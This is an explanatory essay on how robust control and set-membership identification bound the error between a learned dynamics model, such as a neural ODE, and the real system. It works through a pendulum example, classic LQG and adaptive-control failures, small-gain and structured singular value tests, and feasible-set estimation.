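# Set-membership identification and robust control as precedents for bounding the error of learned dynamics models

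## What is missing when a property is proved for a learned model?

Robust control and set-membership identification are branches of control engineering that deal with the difference between a physical system and its mathematical model. In robust control, engineers design one controller for a set of models, so that it still works if the real system differs somewhat from their best guess. In set-membership identification, they compute such a set from measurements. Control engineers have worked on these problems since the late 1960s, mostly with linear models.

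Engineers now train neural networks to imitate physical systems and use verification software to prove properties of the networks, for instance that a modelled car never comes too close to the one in front. Whether the real car keeps its distance also depends on how far the network's predictions can differ from the car's behaviour, and the proof does not bound that difference.

### A pendulum modelled 5% too short

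A pendulum with a motor at its pivot is enough to fix the vocabulary. The *state* is the list of numbers that, together with the inputs from now on, settles what the system will do: here the angle θ from the vertical and the angular velocity. The *input* is what an operator or a controller can choose, in this case the motor's torque τ, scaled so that it counts directly as an angular acceleration. A *dynamics model* is a rule that gives the next state, or the state's rate of change, from the current state and input. For a frictionless pendulum of length l, mechanics supplies the rule

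angular acceleration = −(g/l) sin θ + τ,

where g is 9.81 m/s². In a *neural ordinary differential equation*, or neural ODE, a neural network takes the place of the formula on the right-hand side. The network gives the rate of change and a numerical solver adds up the changes over time. The idea dates from 2018, and Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, count the modelling of dynamical systems as one of its two main uses.

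Now suppose that the real pendulum is 1 metre long and the model behaves like one of 0.95 metres. Measuring the rod badly could cause this error, and training a network on poor recordings could cause a similar one. The model's small swings take 1.96 seconds and the real ones take 2.01, a difference hardly anyone would notice over a single swing.

Over a longer time the error adds up. This can be seen in the model's *reachable set*, the set of all states it can attain at a given time from given initial states, inputs and uncertainties. If the pendulum is released from rest somewhere between 9 and 11 degrees with the motor off, the model's reachable angles after 20 seconds run from about 2 to 3 degrees, while the real pendulum's run from about 8.6 to 10.4. An engineer can therefore prove rigorously that the modelled pendulum is within 4 degrees of the vertical at that moment, but the real pendulum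 will be outside that range every time.

### What the proof covers

Software can compute outer approximations of the reachable sets of neural ODEs, which are somewhat larger than the true sets but easier to describe. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues call such an approximation sound if it contains every output that the network produces from the permitted starting points. Their definition refers only to the network, not to a physical system. In one case study, they took a standard benchmark for adaptive cruise control and ran the same neural network controller against three models of the vehicles: the original equations, a linear neural ODE and a nonlinear neural ODE, the last two trained on simulation data. The three reachable sets were largely similar, and in all three the distance between the cars stayed safe. The computation took 14.9 seconds for the original equations, 0.86 seconds for the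 linear neural ODE and 998.7 seconds for the nonlinear one. Each result is a proof about one model. Their agreement is reassuring, but only because the original equations were available for comparison, and for a real car there would only be recordings.

Guarantees about a real system that rest on a model all have the same logical form:

*If the real system belongs to the set M, then the property holds.*

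A proof shows that every member of M has the property, but no computation on the model can settle whether the real system belongs to M. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) state in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* that a verified property carries over to the system only if the model accounts for all deviations between the two. The control theorist Robert Bitmead makes a similar argument from the philosophy of science in *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025). He argues that advance guarantees of performance come from hypothesis and deduction alone, and that only implementation and measurement can validate them.

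Verifying a neural network by itself means choosing a set M whose only member is the network, which assumes that the model error is zero. For the pendulum, the guarantee is then that if the real pendulum behaves exactly like one that is 0.95 metres long, it will be within 4 degrees of the vertical after 20 seconds. This is true, but it is of no use if the real pendulum is 1 metre long.

The remedy is a larger M. Control engineers start with a *nominal model*, their single best guess, and specify a set of allowed errors and disturbances around it. Together these form an *uncertainty model*. Suppose M contains every frictionless pendulum whose length is within 10% of the nominal 0.95 metres, a range that includes the real one. Some properties can still be proved. For example, with the motor off, no member of M ever swings past 11 degrees, so neither does the real pendulum. After 20 seconds,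 however, the fastest and slowest members of M have drifted more than a full swing apart, and M allows every angle from −11 to 11 degrees. The false claim about 4 degrees can no longer be proved, but neither can the true claim that the real pendulum is beyond 8 degrees. Losing the true claim is an example of *conservatism*, the loss that comes from guarding against behaviours that the model set allows but the real system cannot show.

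Mathiesen, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Neural Approximations of Nonlinear Dynamics*, carry out this enlargement for neural networks. Write f for the system's true dynamics and N for the network. If f(x) and N(x) differ by at most ε at every state x in some region, then any trajectory of the system within that region is also a trajectory of

rate of change of x = N(x) + d, with |d| ≤ ε,

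and whatever holds for all trajectories of this second system holds for the first. To establish ε they cut the region into boxes. In each box they replace f by a linear approximation with a proven bound on the remainder, and a network verifier searches for a state at which the gap exceeds ε. If it finds a candidate, they check it against f itself. A candidate that turns out to be an artefact of the approximation leads them to split the box and search again; if the search comes up empty, they have proved the bound for that box. The method handles systems of up to seven dimensions.

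But each of these steps uses f, or at least known linear functions that enclose it. That suits an engineer who has the equations and wants a network as a more convenient substitute. When the system can only be accessed through measurements, f is unknown and ε has to be obtained another way. *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (2025) assumes a limit on how fast the true dynamics can vary from one state to the next (a Lipschitz constant), uses it to bound the learned model's error, and requires the verified condition to hold with that much margin. As of July 2026, there was no generally accepted way to avoid such assumptions. Classical linear reduced-order models, which simplify detailed simulations, came with a certified bound on the error of each prediction, but according to *Reduced-Order Models* (2026), no accepted construction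 yet provides one for a neural dynamics model.

### Disturbance and model error

The *residual* is the difference between a measurement and the nominal model's prediction. It has two parts:

residual = (effect of the input or state) + (disturbance).

The part that depends on the input or state is *model error*, and it is there because the nominal model is wrong. The *disturbance* is the part that would stay the same if the input were different. If an instrument on the pendulum measures angular acceleration in rad/s², the equation becomes

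residual = 0.52 sin θ + d.

The number 0.52 is the difference between 9.81/0.95 and 9.81, and d stands for draughts, floor vibrations and instrument noise.

In tests with swings of up to 10 degrees, the model error never exceeds 0.09, but at 90 degrees it is 0.52. Someone who took the whole residual for noise would estimate the noise level from the small swings and rely on it for the large ones, where it is too low.

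Feedback makes model error more serious, because the real system can be unstable when the modelled one is stable. Suppose the motor is meant to carry most of the pendulum's weight, so that a person can move it with one finger. The controller applies a torque of 10θ away from the vertical, plus a little damping. For small angles, gravity in the model pulls back with 10.33θ, which leaves 0.33θ to return the pendulum to the vertical, so the modelled system is stable. Real gravity pulls back with only 9.81θ, so the motor overcompensates by 0.19θ and the real pendulum drifts away from the vertical, faster the further it gets. Adding noise of limited size to the model will not reproduce this, because it only moves the modelled pendulum around its resting place. More generally, Smith and Doyle (1992) state in *Model Validation* that a linear model whose only uncertainty is additive noise cannot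 account for a loss of stability that the nominal model does not predict.

The model error in this example is zero at the vertical, but the pendulum still fails because the slope of the error there is 0.52 and the controller left a margin of 0.33. *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (2026) contains a theorem with a similar condition for contraction metrics. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance under which neighbouring trajectories always draw together. A metric for the model is also valid for the true system if the margin in the proof exceeds a weighted sum of two bounds, one on the size of the model error and one on how steeply it changes with the state. For learned models, the bound on steepness is the more demanding of the two.

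Mathiesen and colleagues call their d a bounded disturbance, although in the terms used here it is model error. Treating the error as a disturbance is valid within their region, because a d that may vary freely up to ε includes the actual error as a special case. But it discards information, such as the fact that the pendulum's error vanishes at the vertical, which makes the analysis more conservative.

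Smith and Doyle point out that an engineer who sees only inputs and outputs could, broadly speaking, attribute the whole residual to noise or to model error. A residual of 0.09 at 10 degrees may come from a wrong length in the model or from a steady draught. In practice, engineers run many experiments to tell the two apart. Here, repeating the measurement at 60 degrees would help.

### The gap between identification and robust control

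Around 1960 control engineers began to design controllers from explicit mathematical models, and they soon needed ways to obtain such models from data. The field of system identification grew out of this need. From the mid-1970s it was dominated by prediction-error methods, which choose the parameters that minimize the difference between the model's predictions and the measurements. Engineers judged the result with several statistical checks. Gevers, Bombois and colleagues (2002), in *Model validation for control and controller validation in a prediction error identification*, list checks including whether the residuals look like white noise, whether they correlate with the input, and how uncertain the estimated parameters are.

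Robust control, whose mainstream theory dates from the 1980s, needed a bound on the model error at each frequency, which identification did not provide. Gevers and colleagues describe a "huge gap" between the two fields by the end of the decade. Smith's Caltech doctoral thesis, *Model Validation for Uncertain Systems* (1990), had already explained the mismatch. Robust design guards against both additive noise and perturbations of the system, while the popular identification methods attributed all uncertainty to noise, and this had held back the practical use of robust control. Two years later Smith and Doyle added that the theory yields controllers that are robust on paper but "makes no statements" about the physical system. Engineers could not apply the theory until the uncertainty had been identified, and no method existed for doing this in models with both noise and model error.

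In June 1992, a month before that paper appeared, sixty-nine researchers from nine countries met for three days in Santa Barbara to discuss the problem. The proceedings, *The Modeling of Uncertainty in Control Systems* (1994), contain twelve keynote essays and nineteen technical papers. Afterwards, some groups pursued set-membership identification, which looks for all systems compatible with the data, and others developed tests that can refute an uncertainty model. Gevers and colleagues stayed with prediction-error methods and used them to derive sets that contain the true system with a chosen probability. They objected that the worst-case alternatives rest on prior assumptions that are hard to check and tend to produce sets that are too large.

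### Why data alone give no bound

The objection about prior assumptions is fair, but some assumptions are unavoidable. Milanese and Taragna (2005) state at the start of their survey, *H∞ set membership identification*, that a finite number of noisy measurements cannot give a finite bound on the error without assumptions about both the system and the noise.

Even if an engineer measures the pendulum model's error at 5 and 10 degrees without noise, a curve through both points can take any value at 7 degrees. The data don't constrain the error at 60 degrees either. If the measurements contain noise that could be arbitrarily large, even the errors at 5 and 10 degrees are uncertain, because every reading is compatible with every true value.

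An assumption about how steeply the model error can change bounds the error between the measured points. If it changes by at most 1 rad/s² per radian of angle, then between two exact measurements 5 degrees apart it can exceed the larger measured error by no more than about 0.04 rad/s². Statistical identification has its own assumptions, typically that the real system is one member of a family with a few unknown parameters and that the noise is random with a known distribution. Milanese and Taragna observe that in most applications no choice of parameters makes the model equal to the system. The limit on steepness is a simpler assumption, but that doesn't make it safer. It comes from outside the data, and if the engineer sets it too low, the real pendulum may lie outside M without causing any computation to fail.

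## How does robust control describe model error?

Robust control grew out of failures in the 1970s and early 1980s, when controllers that were optimal or provably stable for one model turned out to tolerate almost no error in that model.

### Two failures

In the early 1970s many theorists had high hopes for linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) control. The engineer supplies a linear model with random noise, plus weights on squared deviations and squared control effort, and the method returns the controller that minimizes their weighted sum on average. In this controller, a Kalman filter estimates the state from noisy measurements, and a feedback gain turns the estimate into an input. Safonov and Fan (1997), in *Editorial*, report poor results when engineers applied LQG to realistic problems. A controller for a Trident submarine made the vessel surface unexpectedly in simulations of moderately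 rough seas, and a design study for the F-8C Crusader aircraft was also disappointing.

There was some theoretical comfort for controllers that measure every state directly. With these, the optimal feedback tolerates any increase in the strength of the actuator, a reduction by half, or a phase shift of up to 60 degrees. In 1978 John Doyle, then a consultant at Honeywell, showed that no such guarantee survives once a Kalman filter is in the loop. His counterexample has two states, one input u and one measurement y:

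rate of change of x₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w

rate of change of x₂ = x₂ + u + w

y = x₁ + v

Here w and v are white noise of intensity σ and 1, and the cost to minimize is the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u². The optimal controller has a feedback gain of f = 2 + √(4 + q) and a filter gain of d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose that the actuator delivers mu when the controller asks for u, while the design assumes m = 1. One of the conditions for stability is then

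m < 1 + 1/(df).

If q and σ are both 60, the gains d and f are both 10, and the loop becomes unstable if the actuator is just over 1% stronger or slightly more than 7% weaker than assumed. Raising q or σ shrinks the upper margin towards zero, and the margin always stays below 6.25% because d and f always exceed 4. Doyle noted that the margins get worse when the designer penalizes control effort less or assumes more noise in the system, although both were then commonly recommended as ways to make a design less sensitive. *Robust and optimal control* (Doyle, 1996) calls the earlier guarantees for fully measured states "of no practical value".

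The other failure concerned adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters while they run. By 1980 several groups had proved such controllers stable, but the proofs assumed that the designer knows the system's relative degree, roughly the number of integrations between input and output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1982), in *Robustness of Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, and again Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tried out what happens when the assumption is false. Their simulated system was

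y = 2/(s + 1) · 229/(s² + 30s + 229) · u.

Here s stands for differentiation, so y = 2/(s + 1) · u means that the rate of change of y is −y + 2u. The second factor is close to 1 for slow signals and matters only for fast ones. The controller's model left out this factor, so it had a relative degree of one instead of the system's three.

The controller applied u = k_y·y + k_r·r, where r is the command, and adjusted k_y and k_r to make the system respond like 3/(s + 3). If the model were right, any negative k_y would give a stable loop. With the second factor included, a fixed k_y keeps the loop stable only down to about −17.

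In one of the 1985 simulations, the command was constant and a sinusoidal disturbance of amplitude 0.5 entered at the output. The output seemed to settle, but k_y kept drifting until the loop became unstable. The adaptation rule caused this drift because it changes each parameter in proportion to the product of the error and a measured signal. When the error and the signal contain the same sinusoid, their product generally has a non-zero average, so the parameter grows steadily. Another simulation had no disturbance, but its command contained a sinusoid at 16.1 rad/s, the frequency at which the controlled system lags by half a cycle. Because of this lag, feedback that should have reduced the error reinforced it, and the loop became unstable. The loop remained stable when a similar command used a sinusoid at 8 rad/s.

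The 1982 version reported instability from disturbances of a few millionths and concluded that existing adaptive algorithms were not serious practical alternatives to other methods. The 1985 version used disturbances between 0.1 and 3 and reached a milder conclusion, recommending the algorithms only where a backup controller or similar safeguard could guarantee stability. It also stated that the time to instability grows with the inverse square of the disturbance, so a very small disturbance would have to persist for a long time to cause instability.

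Karl Johan Åström offered a different explanation in a commentary printed with the 1985 paper. A constant command carries enough information to determine only one parameter. If the controller adjusts two, the pair can drift along a curve until the omitted dynamics make the loop unstable. A command containing a large enough low-frequency sinusoid would determine both. Rohrs and colleagues agreed that such excitation helps, but warned that the amount of model error it protects against may be extremely small. In *Trustable Autonomous Systems Using Adaptive Control*, Matsutani, Annaswamy and colleagues later gave a solution for linear systems whose states are all measurable, which keeps the parameters inside a fixed region.

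### Why noise cannot stand in for model error

As the pendulum with the assisting motor showed, noise of limited size cannot reproduce the instability that a model error causes. For a linear loop with a fixed controller and a single state x, the reason can be read off the equation:

rate of change of x = −ax + d, with a > 0 and |d| ≤ D.

The solution satisfies |x(t)| ≤ |x(0)|e^(−at) + D/a. However the disturbance varies, its effect on x never exceeds D/a. If the model has an error of δx instead, the equation becomes

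rate of change of x = −(a − δ)x,

and x grows exponentially as soon as δ exceeds a. When x is small the error term may be far smaller than D, but it grows along with x. With more states the argument is the same: a disturbance adds a term to the equation, while a model error changes the matrix that determines whether solutions grow or decay. The adaptive loop escaped this reasoning because it was nonlinear. There the disturbance could move the controller's parameters, and the omitted dynamics did the rest.

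A larger noise allowance would therefore not have prevented either design from failing. Gevers notes in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control* that a controller that is optimal for one system may destabilize another that is very close to it. For this reason, robust control designs the controller for the worst system in a set.

### Errors that depend on frequency

A linear system turns a sinusoid of frequency ω into another sinusoid of the same frequency. The complex number P(jω) records the change: its size is the amplification and its angle is the phase shift. This makes it possible to state the model error separately for each frequency. If P is the nominal model and P̃ the real system, the two most common descriptions are

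additive: P̃ = P + WΔ

multiplicative: P̃ = (1 + WΔ)P.

Δ is unknown, except that it is stable and satisfies |Δ(jω)| ≤ 1 at every frequency. The *weight* W is known and sets the size of the permitted error. In the multiplicative form, |W(jω)| = 0.2 means that the true response at that frequency lies in a disc in the complex plane, centred on the nominal response and with a radius of 20% of its magnitude. For Doyle's counterexample, a constant weight of 0.01 describes an actuator that may be up to 1% too strong or too weak.

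Weights usually rise with frequency because the small delays and vibrations that a model omits affect fast signals most. Where |W| exceeds 1, the disc contains zero, so the engineer does not know the sign of the response.

Not every error fits these two forms. In the pendulum example, lengths within 10% of 0.95 metres give values of g/l between 9.39 and 11.47, or 10.43 + 1.04δ with δ between −1 and 1. For small angles,

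angular acceleration = −(10.43 + 1.04δ)θ + τ.

The unknown δ sits inside the dynamics, but a change of notation takes it out. Write z for θ and v for δz. The equation becomes

angular acceleration = −10.43z − 1.04v + τ,

which contains only known numbers, and all the uncertainty is in the separate relation v = δz.

Engineers do the same with larger systems. They collect all unknown parts in one block Δ and all known parts in another block M. With w for the external inputs and e for the outputs of interest, the equations are

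z = M₁₁v + M₁₂w

e = M₂₁v + M₂₂w

v = Δz.

Eliminating z and v gives

e = [M₂₂ + M₂₁Δ(I − M₁₁Δ)⁻¹M₁₂]w.

This description is called *linear fractional* because Δ also appears in a denominator. Additive and multiplicative errors are special cases of it. For the pendulum, the description reduces to θ = τ/(s² + 10.43 + 1.04δ). If M is stable, an allowed Δ can cause instability only through the inverse of I − M₁₁Δ, which represents the feedback loop between M₁₁ and Δ.

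### The small-gain theorem

The *gain* of a stable system is the largest factor by which it can amplify a signal, measured by the square root of the signal's energy. For a linear system it equals the peak of the frequency response, which control engineers call the H∞ norm. The small-gain theorem, which dates from the 1960s, states:

*If M₁₁ and Δ are stable and the product of their gains is less than 1, the loop they form is stable.*

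For the proof, let an external signal r enter the loop, so that z = M₁₁v + r and v = Δz. Write γ for the product of the two gains and ‖z‖ for the size of z up to some time T. One trip around the loop multiplies the size by at most γ, so

‖z‖ ≤ γ‖z‖ + ‖r‖, and hence ‖z‖ ≤ ‖r‖/(1 − γ).

The bound does not depend on T, so an input of finite energy cannot produce a signal that grows without limit. The argument does not require Δ to be linear. Safonov and Fan recall that until the mid-1970s, linear control theorists regarded the theorem as an "exotic plaything" of their nonlinear colleagues.

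The theorem alone gives only a sufficient condition for stability. Doyle describes robust control's contribution as showing that the condition is also necessary. If the gain of M₁₁ reaches 1 at some frequency, some stable Δ with gain at most 1 returns a sinusoid of that frequency to its starting point with the same amplitude and phase, so the oscillation sustains itself. The test is therefore exact for the set of all Δ with gain up to 1, and any conservatism comes from the choice of that set.

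For a multiplicative error the test takes a simple form. Let L be the nominal loop, meaning the controller followed by the model, and let T = L/(1 + L). Then

1 + (1 + WΔ)L = (1 + L)(1 + WΔT),

so M₁₁ is −WT, and the loop is stable for every allowed Δ exactly when |WT| stays below 1 across all frequencies. Where the model is poor and W is large, T has to be small, which means that the controller must not react strongly to signals it cannot predict.

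### A delay of a tenth of a second

Suppose a system integrates its input and the controller multiplies the measured error by k, so the nominal loop is k/s. The model predicts stability for every positive k. The real loop also contains a delay of unknown length, up to τ = 0.1 seconds.

A delay of τ multiplies the response at frequency ω by e^(−jωτ). The relative error is e^(−jωτ) − 1, whose size is never more than ωτ, so W = 0.1ω is a valid weight. For this loop T = k/(s + k), and

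|WT| = 0.1ωk/√(ω² + k²).

This rises with frequency and approaches 0.1k. The small-gain test therefore guarantees stability for k below 10.

The exact limit on k is higher, at about 15.7. A sinusoid of frequency ω = k keeps its amplitude around the loop, and the integrator delays it by a quarter of a cycle. The oscillation sustains itself when the time delay adds another quarter cycle, which happens at kτ = π/2. An engineer who relies on the test therefore gives up more than a third of the usable gain.

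The set defined by W = 0.1ω includes the system (1 − 0.1s)/s, which becomes unstable when k exceeds 10. This system resembles a delay at low frequencies, but its relative error grows without limit as the frequency rises, whereas the error from a true delay never exceeds 2. A weight that follows the true maximum, 2 sin(0.05ω) up to 31.4 rad/s and 2 above that, raises the guaranteed range to about k = 14.8, so most of the conservatism in this case came from choosing a convenient weight. The remaining gap comes from the discs, which contain errors of the right size with phases that no delay of up to 0.1 seconds produces, so some conservatism would remain with any weight.

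### Several errors at once

Real systems have errors in several places, such as the actuator, the sensor and the mass of a load. In the linear fractional form, Δ then has separate blocks along its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Smith and Doyle mention that engineers sometimes simplify the design by merging several blocks into a single "covering" block, which can be very conservative.

Take two errors, δ₁ in the actuator and δ₂ in the sensor, and suppose that at some frequency

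M₁₁ = [0, 10; 0.05, 0].

The output of δ₂ is amplified ten times on its way to the input of δ₁, while signals in the other direction shrink to a twentieth. The gain of this matrix, its largest singular value, is 10, so the small-gain test guarantees stability only for errors below 0.1. But with two separate errors, the loop reaches the edge of instability only if 1 − 0.5δ₁δ₂ = 0, which requires at least one of them to have a magnitude of 1.41 or more. The test's limit is lower because it also allows for a connection that doesn't exist in the system, from the input of the actuator error to the output of the sensor error.

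The *structured singular value*, written μ, measures the danger without such connections. Packard and Doyle (1993), in *The Complex Structured Singular Value*, define it as

μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest Δ with the given block structure for which I − MΔ has no inverse),

and as 0 if there is no such Δ. In the example, μ is 1/1.41 = 0.71. If every block has gain at most 1, the system is robustly stable exactly when it is nominally stable and μ(M₁₁(jω)) stays below 1 at all frequencies.

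Computing μ exactly is difficult in general, so software computes bounds on both sides. One way to get an upper bound is to change the units in which the signals between the blocks are expressed. This leaves μ the same but alters the largest singular value. If the engineer rescales the example by a factor of 14.1, the entries 10 and 0.05 both become 0.71, and so does the largest singular value. In general the computer searches over scaling matrices D for the lowest value. The condition that the bound lies below β can be written as

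M*DM − β²D < 0,

where M* is the conjugate transpose of M and the inequality means that the matrix on the left is negative definite. Packard and Doyle point out that this condition is convex in D, which makes the search tractable. For up to three full blocks of complex perturbations, the best scaling gives μ exactly. The lower bound comes from searching for a perturbation that actually destabilizes the system. If the two bounds are close, the engineer knows that little conservatism remains relative to the chosen set.

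Matters are worse when some of the unknowns are real numbers, like the length of a pendulum. Suppose that the motor again applies a torque of 10θ away from the vertical, with a damping torque of 0.1 times the angular velocity. The loop around δ then has M₁₁ = −1.04/(s² + 0.1s + 0.43), whose gain peaks at about 15.9. The small-gain test permits |δ| up to 0.063. Yet a constant δ only does harm if it makes the net stiffness 0.43 + 1.04δ negative, which takes a δ below −0.41. The test is this cautious because it also allows for errors that shift the phase at the pendulum's resonance, and a wrong length cannot do that. (The true length of 1 metre corresponds to δ = −0.60, which is beyond both limits.)

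Restricting μ to real perturbations removes this conservatism in principle, but the real μ is hard to compute. Fu proved in *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* that even deciding whether it is zero is NP-hard. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can therefore guarantee an upper bound within any fixed factor of the true value, or even within a factor that grows exponentially with the problem size. This is a worst-case result, and typical problems may be much easier. For instance, Young and Doyle developed an algorithm for mixed real and complex perturbations that usually gives good lower bounds, which can reveal a dangerous error but cannot rule one out.

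Engineers can also use μ to check performance. They add a fictitious block connecting the output they want to keep small to the disturbance input. If the enlarged system passes the μ test, the real system keeps that output within the required limit for every allowed model error. The drawback is that performance and model error must use the same measure, the H∞ norm. Doyle says, "We compromised on performance to get one norm that let us do everything." The H∞ norm assumes a disturbance concentrated at the frequency where the system is most sensitive, but most real disturbances spread over many frequencies.

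Finding a controller that minimizes μ is harder than computing μ for a given controller. Packard and Doyle reported that nobody had found a convex method for finding one, even when minimizing the upper bound on μ instead.

### Nonlinear blocks

The small-gain theorem applies to nonlinear blocks, but it uses only their gain. An *integral quadratic constraint* can express more. It is an inequality, quadratic in the signals z and v, that every allowed block v = Δ(z) satisfies over time. A gain of at most 1 corresponds to

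∫(z² − v²) dt ≥ 0.

The function tanh, a common activation function in neural networks, satisfies another one. Its output always lies between 0 and its input, so

∫v(z − v) dt ≥ 0.

Consider the system

rate of change of x = −x − 5 tanh(x).

The system ẋ = −x − 5 tanh(x) is stable, since both terms push x towards zero. With z = x and v = tanh(z), the linear part is M₁₁ = −5/(s + 1), which has a gain of 5, so the small-gain test fails. The second constraint, that the integral of v(z − v) is at least zero, does prove stability. If the loop could sustain a signal without external input, z would equal M₁₁v, and the integral would be a sum over all frequencies of |v|²(Re M₁₁(jω) − 1). The factor in brackets is −5/(1 + ω²) − 1, which is negative at every frequency, so the constraint can hold only if v is zero. The general theorem, which Megretski and Rantzer published in 1997, makes this argument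 rigorous for systems with external inputs and for many kinds of constraint.

The earlier tests are special cases. For the constraint on gain, the same calculation requires |M₁₁|² − 1 to be negative, which is the small-gain condition. If several blocks each have their own positive multiplier, the condition becomes M*DM − D < 0, which is the upper bound for μ with β = 1.

In *Performance Guarantees in Learning and Robust Control*, Boczar (2019) describes integral quadratic constraints as the most general of these tools and extends them from proving stability to proving how fast the state converges. He solves a small convex optimization problem to certify that the state of a partly unknown feedback loop shrinks at a given exponential rate. He applies this method to linear systems in feedback with a sigmoid function, a smooth S-shaped nonlinearity like tanh. Related work uses the same constraints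 to prove how fast optimization algorithms converge.

The method suits neural networks because a network consists of linear maps and simple activation functions. The linear maps can go into M and the activations into Δ, with one diagonal entry each, so the matrix inequality grows with the number of activations. The error of a learned dynamics model can occupy another block of Δ, so that one calculation covers both the network and its mismatch with the real system. The constraints on the activations follow from their formulas, but the engineer has to supply the bound on the model error because it has no formula.

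## How does set-membership identification turn data into a set of models?

Set-membership identification can supply the set of models that robust control needs. The engineer states a bound on the noise, without giving it a probability distribution, and the computer looks for every model that could have produced the data with noise within that bound.

### From states to parameters

The method began as a way to estimate the state of a system whose equations are known. The usual tool for this, the Kalman filter, treats disturbances as random. In the late 1960s Hans Witsenhausen and Fred Schweppe instead assumed only that the disturbances stay within known limits, so their estimate was a set of possible states. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971) credit Witsenhausen with the approach and Schweppe with an algorithm that encloses the possible states in an ellipsoid, which a computer can store as a centre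 and a matrix.

Bertsekas and Rhodes solved the problem exactly for a limit on total energy. If the weighted squares of the initial error, the disturbance and the measurement noise add up to at most 1 over the whole experiment, the possible states x form the ellipsoid

(x − c)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1 − δ².

The centre c and the matrix Σ obey the equations of a Kalman filter. The number δ² is the accumulated weighted square of the residuals. The ellipsoid shrinks as the fit gets worse, because a poor fit uses up much of the noise budget and leaves fewer models consistent with the data. An engineer who sets the budget too low therefore also gets a small set, which is easy to mistake for precision.

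More often the limit applies at each instant, as with a sensor accurate to half a degree at every reading. The possible states then do not form an ellipsoid, and generally no short list of numbers describes them. Like Schweppe, Bertsekas and Rhodes enclosed them in an ellipsoid, but they used a gain that the engineer can compute before the experiment.

In 1982, two papers applied the idea to unknown parameters, which can be treated as constant states. Eli Fogel and Yih-Fang Huang enclosed the possible parameter values in ellipsoids, while Mario Milanese and Gustavo Belforte computed an interval for each parameter.

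### Each measurement cuts out a strip

Both papers concern models that are linear in their parameters:

y = φᵀθ + e, with |e| ≤ ε.

Here θ is the list of unknown parameters (no longer the pendulum's angle), e is the noise, and the *regressor* φ is a list of known quantities. The model may still be nonlinear in the state. For the pendulum, g/l is the parameter and the regressor contains the sine of the angle.

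A measurement y with regressor φ rules out every parameter vector θ for which |y − φᵀθ| exceeds the noise bound ε. The remaining values of θ form a strip between two parallel planes 2ε/‖φ‖ apart, so a larger regressor gives a narrower strip. The *feasible set* is the intersection of the strips from all the measurements. It contains the true parameters if the noise bound and the form of the model are right.

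With a single parameter the strips are intervals. Take y = θu + e with |e| ≤ 0.5 and three measurements:

- u = 1 and y = 2.3 allow θ from 1.8 to 2.8.
- u = 2 and y = 3.8 allow θ from 1.65 to 2.15.
- u = −1 and y = −1.6 allow θ from 1.1 to 2.1.

The feasible set is the interval from 1.8 to 2.1, with centre 1.95 and radius 0.15.

This interval depends on the assumed noise bound as much as on the data. With ε = 0.4, the same measurements give 1.9 to 2.0, and with ε = 0.35 they leave only 1.95. For any smaller ε the set is empty, which means the data contradict the assumptions. If the noise can actually reach 0.5, the true θ may be 1.82, which both smaller sets exclude.

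### Polytopes and boxes

With several parameters, N measurements produce a polytope, a body with flat faces. It has at most 2N faces, but the number of corners can grow much faster. Lauricella and Fagiano work with the exact polytope in *Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy*.

Many of the constraints are usually redundant. A constraint is redundant if no θ that satisfies all the others can violate it, and software can check this. *Uncertainty Quantification of Set-Membership Estimation in Control and Perception* (Tang, Lasserre and Yang, 2023) extended this test to noise bounds on whole vectors, which give curved constraints, and removed over 90% of the constraints in a pendulum example. In the three-point example, the second measurement is redundant even though it has the narrowest strip, because the other two already exclude everything it excludes.

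The simplest approximation is a box. For each parameter, one linear program finds the smallest feasible value and another the largest. Taragna (2019), in *Set Membership Estimation Theory*, did this for a real position sensor whose voltage is nearly proportional to position over a range of about two centimetres. With position errors of up to 0.5 mm, the sensor's gain had to lie between 541 and 558 volts per metre. A cruder method, which calculates how far noise of that size could shift a least-squares estimate, gave 516 to 588. This range is about four times as wide because it allows for every error the noise could have caused, including errors that the measurements rule out.

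A box ignores how the parameters depend on each other. Suppose y = a + bu + e with |e| ≤ 0.5, and the measurements are 9 at u = 4 and 13 at u = 6. The feasible set is a thin parallelogram, because a steeper slope b requires a lower offset a, and its area is 0.5. The smallest box around it runs from −1.5 to 3.5 in a and from 1.5 to 2.5 in b, with an area of 5. At u = 5, every feasible model predicts an output between 10.5 and 11.5, but the models in the box predict anything from 6 to 16.

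### Ellipsoids and zonotopes

An ellipsoid can tilt to follow such a shape. The smallest ellipse around the parallelogram has an area of 0.79 and gives the correct range at u = 5. But the excess volume grows with the number of parameters. In ten dimensions, the smallest ellipsoid has about 250 times the volume of the corresponding body it encloses.

Fogel and Huang's method updates the ellipsoid after each measurement, so the computer does not need to keep old data. Let the current ellipsoid be (θ − c)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − c) ≤ 1. The new strip is (y − φᵀθ)² ≤ ε². Any θ that satisfies both inequalities also satisfies their sum, with any weight q ≥ 0 on the second:

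(θ − c)ᵀP⁻¹(θ − c) + q(y − φᵀθ)² ≤ 1 + qε².

This is another ellipsoid. If ν = y − φᵀc is the residual and g = φᵀPφ, its centre and matrix are

c_new = c + qνPφ/(1 + qg)

P_new = [1 + qε² − qν²/(1 + qg)] · [P − qPφφᵀP/(1 + qg)].

According to *Bounded-error constrained state estimation of LTV systems in presence of sporadic measurements* (2022), Fogel and Huang proposed choosing q to minimize either the ellipsoid's volume or the sum of its squared semi-axes. *Ellipsoidal constrained state estimation in presence of bounded disturbances* (2020) recommends minimizing the sum if some measurements are exact, because these flatten the ellipsoid and the volume formula then breaks down.

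For the volume criterion with n parameters, the best q is zero whenever ν² + g/n ≤ ε², so the computer can skip the measurement. Huang and Liu (1992) state in *Final Project Report* that such algorithms generally used less than 20% of the data for updates in simulations. They present this as an advantage because it saves computation and lets fewer rounding errors accumulate.

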